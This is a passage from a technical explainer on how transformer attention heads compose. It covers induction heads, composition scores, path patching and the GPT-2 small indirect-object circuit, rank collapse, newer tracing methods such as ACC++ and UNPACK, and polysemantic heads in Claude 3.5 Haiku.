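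Attention scores have even more terms. The stream that enters layer l is a sum of (1 + H)^(l−1) path terms at every position. A score multiplies the stream at the reading position by the stream at another position, so it has one term for each pair of path terms, or (1 + H)^(2(l−1)) terms. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a first-layer head's score has one term. A second-layer head's score has 169: one that compares the two tokens directly, 12 with Q-composition only, 12 with K-composition only and 144 with both. The count rises to 28,561 in the third layer and about 3.2 × 10²⁴ in the twelfth.

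The number of paths grows so quickly because everything is traced back to the input tokens. One can stop earlier and split the stream into the outputs of individual heads, regardless of what those heads read. Before the twelfth layer, that makes 1 + 11 × 12 = 133 parts and 17,689 pairs per score. The parts no longer refer to tokens, however, so one needs another way to interpret them. Kamath and colleagues faced the same growth in paths when they tried to attribute the influence of one feature on another to heads, since the number of head paths between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They placed features at every layer, so that each path passes through only one head.

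All these counts leave out MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An MLP is nonlinear, so its output for a sum of contributions generally differs from the sum of its outputs for each one. If two heads contribute 3 and −2 to the input of a neuron that sets negative numbers to zero, the neuron outputs 1, but processing the contributions separately and adding the results would give 3. The expansion can run up to the input of an MLP, as Elhage and colleagues show, and from the output of the last MLP to the logits, but not through an MLP itself. Extending a path through an MLP requires replacing it with a linear approximation, which holds only near the particular text it was computed from. Including MLPs in this way also increases the number of paths. With one MLP after each attention layer, each layer has 2 × 13 = 26 choices instead of 13, and twelve layers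 give about 10¹⁷ paths.

### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues analyzed a two-layer model and found that composition served mainly to build induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. For example, after "brown fox and brown", it raises the probability of "fox".

The mechanism needs two heads. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies each token's identity one position forward. The position of "fox" then holds two pieces of information: the token here is "fox", and the token before it was "brown". In the second layer, the induction head's query contains the present token, and its keys contain the previous-token information. Suppose a match gives a score of 5 and everything else gives 0. The model also puts a special start marker at the beginning of the text. Reading from the last "brown", the head computes:

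| Position | Token | Token before it, as copied by the first head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | brown | start marker | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | fox | brown | 5 | 0.974 |
| 4 | and | fox | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | brown | and | 0 | 0.007 |

The head attends to "fox", and its OV circuit copies that token by raising its logit. When no position matches, trained induction heads attend to the start marker and add almost nothing to the output.

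This mechanism uses one of the 169 terms in a second-layer score. Elhage and colleagues write it as Id ⊗ A¹ ⊗ W, where Id means that nothing has moved on the query side, A¹ is the previous-token pattern on the key side, and W = W_Eᵀ W²_QK W¹_OV W_E compares tokens. For induction, W must have large positive entries where a token is compared with itself. Taylor emphasises that the other 168 terms must also stay small or cancel, or they would outweigh the match.

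A single ordinary head cannot do this. A QK circuit that matches identical tokens would attend to the earlier "brown", and copying from there would produce "brown brown". V-composition doesn't help either. A head could attend from the last "brown" to the first one, but an earlier head would have to bring "fox" back to the first "brown", and the mask forbids moving information to earlier positions. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) gives a version of this argument and examines whether a small change to attention would let a single layer perform induction. In principle it would, since building the key shift into the head would make the previous-token head unnecessary.

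Models that keep position information in the residual stream can also use Q-composition. An earlier head attends from the last "brown" to the first one and copies its position, 2. The later head's query then adds one and matches position 3. Models with rotary encoding do not store positions in the stream, so they cannot use this method directly.

Elhage and colleagues tested their account on sequences of random tokens, repeated three times. They used random tokens because in ordinary text, what looks like induction could instead be knowledge of which words tend to follow which. The heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one, although the model had never trained on text like this, which is good evidence that they perform induction.

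The team then examined the weights for evidence of how induction heads work. If the account is right, the K-composition term should match identical tokens and the OV circuit should copy, so both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both. The team had first noticed these heads because of their large K-composition, but that didn't guarantee either result. Large K-composition could also have had negative eigenvalues, and it doesn't constrain the OV circuit.

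Real induction heads can be more elaborate. Some models have a first-layer head that attends slightly further back, which lets a later head match two tokens instead of one. Larger models also go beyond exact matches. According to Bau Lab's *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, language models have token induction heads, which copy text word for word, working in parallel with concept induction heads, which copy meanings and are used in translation.

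Kamath and colleagues traced induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Both steps of the toy mechanism are recognisable. However, the heads that copy "Aunt" forward onto "Sally" do more than attend one token back, because their attention scores come mainly from a match between first names and the titles that precede them. The later heads combine a general preference for names with a specific preference for names of aunts and uncles. Elhage and colleagues regard induction heads as a central driver of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from its own prompt, but that claim needs a different kind of evidence.

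### Measuring composition from the weights

The two-layer model had 144 pairs of heads, and Elhage and colleagues used a composition score to decide which deserved attention. For K-composition it is

‖W²_QK W¹_OV‖ / (‖W²_QK‖ · ‖W¹_OV‖)

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For Q-composition, (W²_QK)ᵀ replaces W²_QK, and for V-composition, W²_OV replaces it. If the later head reads nothing from the subspace that the earlier head writes to, the product and the score are both zero.

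The score cannot exceed 1, and real heads cannot come close to that. Suppose both matrices have rank 64 and treat all 64 directions with equal strength, and the later head reads exactly the directions the earlier one writes. The norm of the matrices' product is then √64 = 8 and the product of their norms is 8 × 8 = 64, so perfect overlap scores 0.125. Two heads whose subspaces point in random directions of a 768-dimensional stream score about 1/√768 = 0.036. Because the range between random and perfect overlap is narrow, Elhage and colleagues subtracted the random-matrix score from their results. Most pairs of heads scored below this baseline.

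The LessWrong post *formalizing composition* describes a fix by Nick Turner and Jack Strand. They divide by a smaller number, √(Σ σ_i(A)² σ_i(B)²), where σ_i(A) is the i-th largest factor by which the matrix A stretches a vector. The perfectly overlapping heads above then score 1, as do any two heads that use the same directions and rank them in the same order of strength.

The original figure of composition scores was wrong. It showed K-composition between one first-layer head and some second-layer heads, and nothing else of note. Chris Olah later published a correction. To save computation, the team's software had moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other. This shortcut works for eigenvalues, as in the copying test, but it can change the Frobenius norm. With

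A = [ 1 0 ; 0 0 ] and B = [ 0 1 ; 0 0 ]

the product AB has norm 1 and BA has norm 0, although all the eigenvalues of both are zero. By accident, the software had measured how far an induction head's queries draw on the subspace that the previous-token head writes to. Induction heads score very highly on that, and other kinds of composition hardly register.

The corrected figure keeps the link to the previous-token head but shows more composition than the paper's text suggests. Two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The account of induction still holds, but the claim that this model had only one composing head in its first layer is wrong.

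Even when computed correctly, the composition score uses only the weights, so it counts directions that real text never activates as much as those that carry all the information. It also combines every direction the heads share, which can hide a strong link confined to a few. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare the heads' weight subspaces using the angles between them. They tested this measure on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went home, Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". It recovered the interactions between heads that earlier work had established for this task more clearly than the composition score did.

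### Do virtual heads matter?

The composition scores for V-composition were low in the two-layer model. But 144 weak virtual heads might still add up to something, so Elhage and colleagues measured their total effect. Ordinary ablation can't do this, because a virtual head has no output of its own to delete. It exists only as a term in the expansion. Their solution was to run the model several times on the same text, feeding the results of one run into the next:

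| Run | What the heads add to the stream | Paths that reach the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | their normal outputs, while the researcher records all attention patterns | all |
| 2 | nothing | the direct path |
| 3 | the outputs they computed in run 2 | up to one head |
| 4 | the outputs they computed in run 3 | up to two heads |

From run 2 on, the recorded patterns replace the computed ones. In run 2 every head calculates an output, but the researcher saves it instead of adding it to the stream. Each saved output therefore depends on the embeddings alone. Run 3 adds these outputs to the stream, and its heads calculate new outputs that include the effects of pairs of heads. Each further run includes paths with one more head. The drop in the model's loss (its prediction error) from one run to the next measures the new paths' contribution. A twelve-layer model with 2.3 × 10¹³ paths would need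 only 14 runs.

In the two-layer model, paths through two heads reduced the loss only slightly. Most of the reduction came from paths through a single head, especially in the second layer. However, the procedure tests only V-composition. The second layer contains the induction heads, whose recorded attention patterns already include the effect of the previous-token head, so the result does not show that composition is unimportant in this model.

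The two-layer result does not settle how much virtual heads matter in deeper models, because it concerns one small model without MLPs. Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads would be much more important in larger models. *Talking Heads* (2024) gives an example of V-composition in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Duplicate-token heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they lower the mover heads' attention to "Tom", and the mover heads copy the remaining name. The step from duplicate-token heads to inhibition heads is V-composition, and the step from inhibition heads to mover heads is Q-composition. The circuit also uses K-composition, from previous-token heads to induction heads. A circuit for one kind of sentence does not measure how much virtual heads contribute to predictions in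 general, but it does show that we cannot assume the two-layer result holds for deeper models.

### What happens when only long paths remain

Dong and colleagues derived the path expansion several months before Elhage and colleagues did, but for a different purpose, which was to find out what stacking attention layers does to the information in a text. They started with a network that had no MLPs or skip connections (the connections that carry the stream past each layer unchanged). There, each layer's output replaces its input, so every path goes through L heads.

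They proved that, under certain conditions, all positions in this network quickly end up with the same vector. In matrix terms, the output approaches rank one. Write the vectors at all positions as one shared vector plus the differences from it, and let r be the size of those differences. After one layer, their size is at most

c · r³, with c = 4βH / √d_k

where β limits the size of the weights. If c = 1 and r starts at 0.5, three layers reduce it to at most 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007.

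The cube arises because the differences between the vectors enter the calculation three times. A head's output differs between two reading positions only if its attention weights differ, and the part of the scores that makes the weights differ contains the differences between vectors twice, once through the queries and once through the keys. The differences enter a third time through the values, which the weights average. As the vectors grow more alike, so do the attention weights, which makes the averaging more uniform. After L layers the bound contains r to the power 3^L, which Dong and colleagues call doubly exponential convergence.

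The theorem guarantees a collapse only if the weights and the initial differences are small enough. With c = 1 and r = 2, the bound grows from layer to layer, so it doesn't show whether a collapse occurs. In experiments, the collapse was more widespread than the theorem guarantees. When the skip connections were removed from the language models BERT, Albert and XLNet, the positions in each model rapidly became alike.

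Skip connections prevent this collapse by adding shorter paths, including the direct path, which preserves all the differences. Dong and colleagues could prove only that infinitely many choices of weights avoid the collapse, and their simplest example switches the heads off by setting all value weights to zero. They left a tight general bound as an open problem. Layer normalisation does not stop the collapse. MLPs can slow it, since a nonlinear function can amplify small differences. MLPs seemed not to help in the experiments, but the team cautioned that removing skip connections from a trained model gives its MLPs inputs unlike those they were trained on.

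The result suggests that long paths contribute little even in ordinary transformers. To test this, Dong and colleagues trained six-layer networks on three small tasks, then computed predictions from random samples of paths of the same length. Paths through a single head reached an accuracy above 0.8 on memorising random labels, 0.6 on sorting letters and 0.65 on deciding which points lie on the outer boundary of a set. Long paths did little better than guessing. They concluded that a transformer behaves like a collection of shallow networks.

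That conclusion is too strong if "shallow" describes the whole computation. The attention patterns along each path come from all the earlier layers, so a path through one late head can depend on a long chain of Q- and K-composition. The path through an induction head, for example, has length one, though the head needs two layers to work. The test also measures each path in isolation, so it can miss a long path whose correction is useful only in combination with other paths. Random sampling is another weakness, because the sorting network has 160 paths through exactly three heads, and if only a handful matter, the average performance of a random sample will not show it.

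## Tracing which heads communicate in a trained model

Researchers find the few paths that matter for a given prediction by choosing one behaviour of a trained model and tracing the heads that produce it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) did this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went home, Tom gave the keys to". GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but researchers still test new tracing methods on its circuit for this task.

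A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. A simple measure of success is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 generated sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Anna" about 35 times as probable as "Tom".

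### Path patching

Ablating a head shows its total effect by every route. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates the effect of one head on another. It needs a second version of each sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Kate and Luke went home, Paul gave the keys to". This version has the same grammar but no repeated name. To test whether an earlier head affects the queries of a later one, a researcher takes these steps:

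1. Run the model on both sentences and record every head's output.
2. Run it again on the original sentence, but give the earlier head its output from the three-name sentence and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Record the query that the later head would now compute.
3. Run the original sentence once more, insert that query into the later head, and let everything after it run normally. Measure how much the logit difference changes.

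Step 2 holds the other heads fixed, which blocks any route through a third head. The MLPs' outputs can still change, so a "direct" connection between two heads can run through MLPs.

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair can compose in three ways, which makes 28,512 possible connections. To avoid testing them all, the team worked backwards, first finding the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those, and so on. This method assumes that each important head has a visible effect when patched alone. If two heads send the same signal, patching either one may change little, so the search can miss both.

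### The circuit for indirect objects

The search led to 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Main attention | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mover | 3 | final "to" → "Anna" | raises the logit of the name it attends to |
| Negative mover | 2 | final "to" → "Anna" | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Inhibition | 4 | final "to" → second "Tom" | the movers' queries |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "Tom" → first "Tom" | the inhibition heads' values |
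| Induction | 4 | second "Tom" → the token after the first "Tom" | the inhibition heads' values |
| Previous-token | 2 | the token after the first "Tom" → first "Tom" | the induction heads' keys |
| Backup mover | 8 | varies | the logits, mainly when the movers are missing |

Three of these heads are weaker, "fuzzy" members of their class, which act mainly on the inhibition heads' keys.

On average, the mover heads put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at a name's position through each head's OV circuit and the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, versus less than 20% for an average head. The negative movers passed the same test with the sign reversed. The team speculated that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce the penalty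 when it is wrong.

The inhibition heads could tell the movers to avoid the name "Tom" or to avoid the place where "Tom" first occurred. To separate these signals, the team patched in the inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. Let p be 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the wrong name. Let t be 1 if the token signal is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name, and −1 if it is reversed. Then

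logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

with a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference. Reversing only the position signal should give −1.32 by this formula. The measured value was −0.99, so the model preferred "Tom". The heads therefore communicate mostly by pointer, passing on where a name is instead of copying the name. Adding text at the start of the sentence made almost no difference, which suggests that the pointer encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "Tom".

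The induction heads also supply this pointer, although induction heads normally raise the logit of the token they attend to. Wang and colleagues did not work out how these heads supply it, but the finding means that identifying a head as an induction head on repeated text is not enough to determine what it contributes on other text.

### Faithful but incomplete

To test the whole account, the team replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three different names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved a clue, because all of those sentences repeat a name. The circuit alone produced a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which the team reports as 87% faithfulness.

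That figure can be high even if the circuit leaves out heads that the model uses. When the team ablated all three mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup movers took over. They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still agree. For example, if a model has two identical routes to the answer and the proposed circuit contains only one, the circuit is faithful. But removing that route from both makes the circuit fail even though the full model still produces the answer.

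A set of 26 heads has 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps between the circuit and the model. A greedy search, which chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The subsets it found mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit is therefore missing interactions that had not been identified.

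The team also checked that every component was necessary by finding, for each one, a condition under which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original, a low threshold. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup, negative and fuzzy heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so on faithfulness alone, half of the circuit looks unnecessary. The smaller circuit did worse when the team removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, though the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

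I find the predictive test more persuasive. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the correct name again, as in "Tom and Anna went home. Anna was tired. Tom gave the keys to". The model ranked the wrong name above the correct one in 23% of these passages, compared with 0.4% of control passages, where the extra sentence mentioned the wrong name instead. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

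The account also leaves out the MLPs. The model could still do the task when any one MLP after the first layer was removed, but it failed when all of them were removed. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLP computation that the circuit diagram doesn't describe.

### A few directions carry the signal

Path patching shows that one head affects another, but not which part of the earlier head's output matters. The composition score should help, since it measures the overlap between two heads' weights. However, in *Talking Heads*, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found that pairs of heads known to interact in GPT-2 small did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They got a much clearer result by first splitting each matrix with the singular value decomposition:

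W_OV = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each term is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the residual stream points along the direction v_k, multiplies the result by σ_k, and writes it along the direction u_k. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms.

Splitting a head into its terms helps because the head's squared composition score is an average of the terms' squared scores, weighted by σ_k². Suppose all 64 terms have equal weight, one has a score of 0.12, and the other 63 have the random score of 0.036. The whole head then scores 0.039, so the average almost hides the one strong link.

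Real heads look much like this. Inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) affects the queries of mover head 9.9, and one of its 64 terms scored five standard deviations above the average for the head. The other inhibition heads also have one dominant term. A duplicate-token head affects the inhibition heads mainly through two terms. The team calls these small subspaces communication channels.

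The team edited the weights to test whether the model uses the channel, since an overlap in the weights does not prove that it does. They measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. Deleting the best-matching term from an inhibition head generally reduced this score by 7 to 14%, although it had little effect in head 7.3, one of the four. When they kept only the best-matching term in each inhibition head, the score fell from 0.7 to about 0.3. When they instead kept only the term with the largest σ in each head, the score fell to 0.04, so a head's strongest direction is a poor guide to what the head sends to a particular receiver.

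Because each term writes along one line, its message is a single number. The team replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a point on that line and moved the point. The mover head avoided the first name in the sentence when the point was on one side and the second name when it was on the other, whichever name was correct. This fits the position signal that Wang and colleagues had found.

Interventions on small subspaces can give misleading results, so the team also patched the channel between pairs of sentences that differed as little as possible. This reduced the logit difference by 97.5% on average but switched the model's answer only 35% of the time. A direction optimised for this task did somewhat better, reducing the difference by 111.5% and switching the answer 45.1% of the time. The channel is a main route for the signal, though not the only one.

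It also explains a failure on a different task. The model read a shopping list, then the same items in another order with one missing, and had to name the missing item. Three terms from the inhibition heads span a space in which different regions direct the mover head to different items on the list. The regions become small and start to break up at around nine or ten items. Setting the three terms to a suitable region by hand raised accuracy on lists of three from 64% to 86%. On lists of eight, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the unaided accuracy on lists of four. This required knowing the correct answer's position, so the experiment shows what the channel can represent but is not a practical fix.

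The method found no such channel for the K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head. That signal may be spread over many directions, since a previous-token head has to pass on the identity of any token. The method also compares two heads' weights directly, so it can miss a signal that an MLP transforms between them. As described in *Talking Heads*, it can't measure Q- or K-composition in models with rotary encoding, which many current models use.

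### Why a head attends to a particular token

In 2025, Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella posed a more specific problem, which they called attention-causal communication. Given a head that attends from position i to position j in one text, the problem is to find a small set of earlier components, and a small subspace they write to, such that removing their contributions in that subspace would stop the head from attending to j. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents an improved method called ACC++.

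The method splits the score twice. The singular value decomposition of the QK circuit gives

score(i, j) = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)

The residual stream x_i is in turn the sum of the embedding and the outputs o_m of all earlier heads and MLPs. Each pair of a component m and a direction k therefore contributes

σ_k (u_k · o_m)(v_k · x_j)

to the score of position j. These contributions add up exactly to the score. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small there are about 7,500 such pairs on the query side alone.

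A large contribution to a score need not cause any attention, because the softmax depends only on score differences:

A_ij = 1 / Σ_l exp(score(i, l) − score(i, j))

Suppose three positions have scores of 5, 3 and 3, so the first gets a weight of 0.79. One signal adds 3 to all three scores, and another adds 2 to the first score only. Removing the first signal leaves the weight at 0.79, even though that signal contributed more to the first position's score. Removing the second reduces the weight to 0.33. A signal's effect on the weight depends on how much it raises the chosen position's score relative to the others.

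The 2025 method used a linear stand-in for the attention weight, which ignores how the softmax levels off once one position has nearly all the attention. ACC++ uses the softmax itself. It ranks the candidate signals by their estimated effect on the weight, then removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. This greedy search finds a small set of signals, but not necessarily the smallest. ACC++ then repeats the procedure on the heads that sent those signals.

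On indirect object identification, the change made the traced graphs much smaller:

| Model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, 2025 method | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Most of the signals use a single direction of the QK circuit. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each signal, then tested whether a judge model could use the description to distinguish texts with a strong signal from random texts. The descriptions worked better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The method still worked on Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, but most of the signals it found there had no description that passed this test.

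Because ACC++ traces each sentence separately, it can also show whether a model uses the same circuit for every sentence. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. Mover head 9.9 appeared in both groups but received very different signals. When the correct name came second, four heads marked it with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the signals were more general cues about parallel structure. Pythia-160M's circuits were instead grouped by the wording of the sentence. The 26-head circuit was an average over both name orders, so it could not show this difference.

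ACC++ needs only one run of the model, and it handles rotary encoding by rotating the stream vectors before they reach the QK circuit, so that each head still has one matrix to decompose. Its main restriction is that each edge explains only why a head attended somewhere, so an earlier head that only supplied the content being moved, by V-composition, would not get an edge. The threshold is also a heuristic, and when an MLP sends a signal, the trace does not continue to whatever caused the MLP to send it.

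*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) does trace through MLPs. Each neuron's input is a sum of contributions from earlier components, so the paper's method, UNPACK, divides the neuron's credit among those components in proportion to their contributions. It treats attention scores similarly and works back to the input tokens. On GPT-2 small, UNPACK recovered the three main links between heads in the circuit, including whether each ran through queries, keys or values. It also identified the correct name as the most important token in 97 of 100 sentences.

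Proportional credit is a convention for dividing credit, however, and doesn't remove the nonlinearity. If two heads contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron's input, their shares are 300% and −200%, and contributions that cancel more closely give even larger shares. UNPACK limits these shares by putting a floor on the denominator. Chen and colleagues compare six versions of their rules and report that their scores for single connections predict the effects of ablation, but a credit share doesn't itself measure the effect of removing a component.

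### Small models trained for one task

The circuit in GPT-2 small might be complicated because the task requires it, or because the model also has to perform many other tasks. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models without MLPs or layer normalisation on a symbolic version of the task. Each text contains a start marker, two different names, one of those names again and a separator. The model must then produce the name that was not repeated.

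One layer with a single head fails, giving each name a probability of about 0.5. One layer with two heads, and the same number of parameters, reaches perfect accuracy. The first head's output points roughly along the sum of the two names, and the second's roughly along the correct name minus the incorrect one. Added together, they give

(Anna + Tom) + (Anna − Tom) = 2 × Anna

Adhikari describes the second head as attending to the repeated name's last occurrence and to the name that isn't repeated. I doubt that this is how the head detects the repetition. In a one-layer model, the query at the separator is always the same, and the key at each name's position contains only that name and its position. For a given first and second name, the ratio of their attention weights therefore cannot depend on which one is repeated. The description is based on attention maps averaged over all names, and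 such an average can favour the unrepeated name because, when a name that attracts a lot of attention is repeated, the repetition also attracts a lot and leaves less for the first occurrence. The information about the repetition must come from the third name, through its value and the attention it takes from the others.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which solved the task by composition. Blocking Q-composition reduced accuracy by about 100%, V-composition by 93% and K-composition by 27%. Even this small task therefore has at least two quite different solutions, and which one a model learns depends on how its heads are arranged.

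Adhikari argues that GPT-2's circuit may be overly complex because the model has to perform many tasks. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because there are only 60 possible texts, all of which appear in every training batch, and the names always occupy the same positions. GPT-2 small has to find names at varying positions among ordinary words.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with MLPs and one attention head per layer on a harder task, finding paths in trees. The input lists the edges of a 16-node tree, then a goal and the root, and the model must output the path from the root to the goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had not seen in training.

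The model works backwards from the goal. Suppose the path is 2 → 7 → 4 → 9, with 9 as the goal. For each edge, the first layer's head copies the parent onto the child's position, so the position of "9" in the edge list also contains "4". It also copies the goal to the end of the text. There, the second layer's head attends to the edge whose child is 9 and copies its parent, 4. The third layer's head uses that result to find 7, and the fourth finds 2. Each of these "deduction heads" moves one step up the tree, so five layers can trace at most five edges.

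To test this, the team replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head passes on only that node's identity, performance should not change. On paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. On longer paths, this explanation failed for the last two heads. There, the model also uses partial paths, which it computes in parallel at otherwise unused positions, and a rule of thumb that favours child nodes with children of their own. The analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the model was trained on shuffled lists.

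This model has one head per layer, so without MLPs it would have only 2⁶ = 64 paths, few enough to examine individually. But it does have MLPs, and Brinkmann and colleagues could read the mechanism from the weights only in the first two layers. For the second layer, they passed each token's output from the first head through the first MLP and checked which tokens the next head's QK circuit matched. In later layers, heads compose through several MLPs, and they found the same analysis intractable. An MLP's response to one node depends on what else the residual stream contains at that position, so there is no fixed matrix from one head to the next. The evidence for the later deduction heads therefore comes from interventions on particular inputs rather than from the weights.

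## When one head does several jobs or several heads share one

Wang and colleagues gave each head in the indirect-object circuit a single label, such as "mover" or "inhibition", after studying one kind of sentence. But the same heads run on every text that GPT-2 small processes, and a mover head may do something unrelated on a page of code. Some behaviours may also be split across several heads.

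In 2023 Anthropic proposed the term "attentional feature" for the unit that researchers would rather describe than individual heads. An attentional feature is a relationship between pairs of tokens and corresponds to some linear combination of the heads that attend between them. The head is the right unit only if each attentional feature has its own head.

### Polysemantic heads and attention superposition

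Suppose a layer has two heads and three attentional features, A, B and C. Here are some ways the heads could carry them:

| Arrangement | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic head | A and B | C |
| Repeated work | A | A again |
| Attention superposition | part of A, B and C | the rest of A, B and C |

A polysemantic head carries out several unrelated behaviours. In attention superposition, a behaviour appears only in the combined output of several heads, each of which also contributes to other behaviours. The hypothesis is that trained models use superposition to represent more attentional features than they have heads, much as MLPs represent more features than they have neurons.

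A polysemantic neuron always involves superposition, but Luger and colleagues point out that a polysemantic head doesn't have to. A neuron writes to the residual stream along one fixed direction. Suppose a neuron writes along (1, 2) and outputs 3 on both Korean text and academic citations. It adds (3, 6) in both cases, so later layers need other neurons to tell the two apart. Using a combination of neurons to identify a meaning is superposition by definition.

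A head can write along many directions, one for each rank-one term of its OV circuit. Suppose one behaviour writes along u₁ and another along u₂. If u₁ and u₂ are orthogonal, a later component that reads only along u₁ receives the first behaviour's output and none of the second's, and no other head is needed to separate them.

The two behaviours still share one softmax, so they compete for attention if the same reading position triggers both. Sharing a head therefore works best for behaviours that are rarely triggered at the same position.

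A head can also have fewer directions than concepts to recognise. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that a head of rank r can recognise more than r concepts if it encodes each one in a combination of a few singular directions. *Beyond Components* (NeurIPS 2025) also uses singular directions to separate independent computations inside a single head. This sharing of directions occurs within one head, unlike attention superposition, which occurs across heads.

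### A head with three behaviours

Luger and colleagues found an unusually clear polysemantic head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had identified this early-layer head as one that computes the width of a line of text, by attending from a newline to the previous newline. On a broad sample of text, the head also did two other things:

| Behaviour | Example | The head attends from | To |
|---|---|---|---|
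| Line width | any text with line breaks | a newline | the previous newline |
| Years | 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776" | "776" | "1" |
| Long words | "interpretability", which it splits into "interpret" and "ability" | "ability" | "interpret" |

These three behaviours covered most of the examples the team looked at. They also rarely compete for attention, since a token can't be both a newline and the end of a year.

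Different tokens can produce similar vectors inside a head, so three behaviours that look distinct might be one. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote the most. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets. Luger and colleagues treat this analysis as a source of hypotheses, not a test, because the directions that vary most may not be the ones that affect the attention scores. They leave a stricter test for future work, which would be to build three heads that each perform one behaviour and check that together they reproduce the original head's output. They also have not determined whether other heads share any of the three behaviours, so it is unknown whether this head involves superposition.

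Knowing that the head handles years was not enough to predict what it does with them. When the team tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only to years from 1000 to 1986. Individual examples had suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999, because the team traced the attention score in them to a match between a feature for the token "1" and a feature for the three digits after it. The team gives no reason for the cut-off, and neither the attention patterns nor the feature matches had revealed it.

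The exceptions are easy to miss because only 13 of the 1,000 years lie beyond the cut-off, so about half of all random samples of fifty years would contain none. Systematically changing one part of the input, as the team did, tests a description better than collecting more examples that fit it.

### A head whose one behaviour is hard to describe

Earlier work had also found a head in the middle of Claude 3.5 Haiku that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. When the model is about to answer, the head attends to the correct option and copies its label. Yet none of the texts that activated the head most strongly were multiple-choice questions. This is unsurprising, since such questions are rare and a whole head is unlikely to be used only for them.

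For this head, principal component analysis produced one continuous cloud with no clusters. Tracing the scores to features was more useful. In multiple-choice questions, dialogues between two speakers and code for classifying sentiment, the key contained something like "this is the relevant content" and the query something like "about to produce that content". The OV circuit then copied that content. But the features differed completely between cases, and the query feature for multiple-choice answers was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could be doing one general thing, or many things that follow the same template.

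Luger and colleagues examined what the head's key weights do to the "correct answer" feature. Other features for relevant content are nearly at right angles to it in the residual stream, but the key weights map them close to it. For example, a key matrix with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0.2, 1) maps the features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) to the keys (1, 0) and (1, 0.2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A query that matches one of these keys will match the other almost as well. The query weights also map query-side features close together. In contrast, the line-width head's weights place year features close only to other year features.

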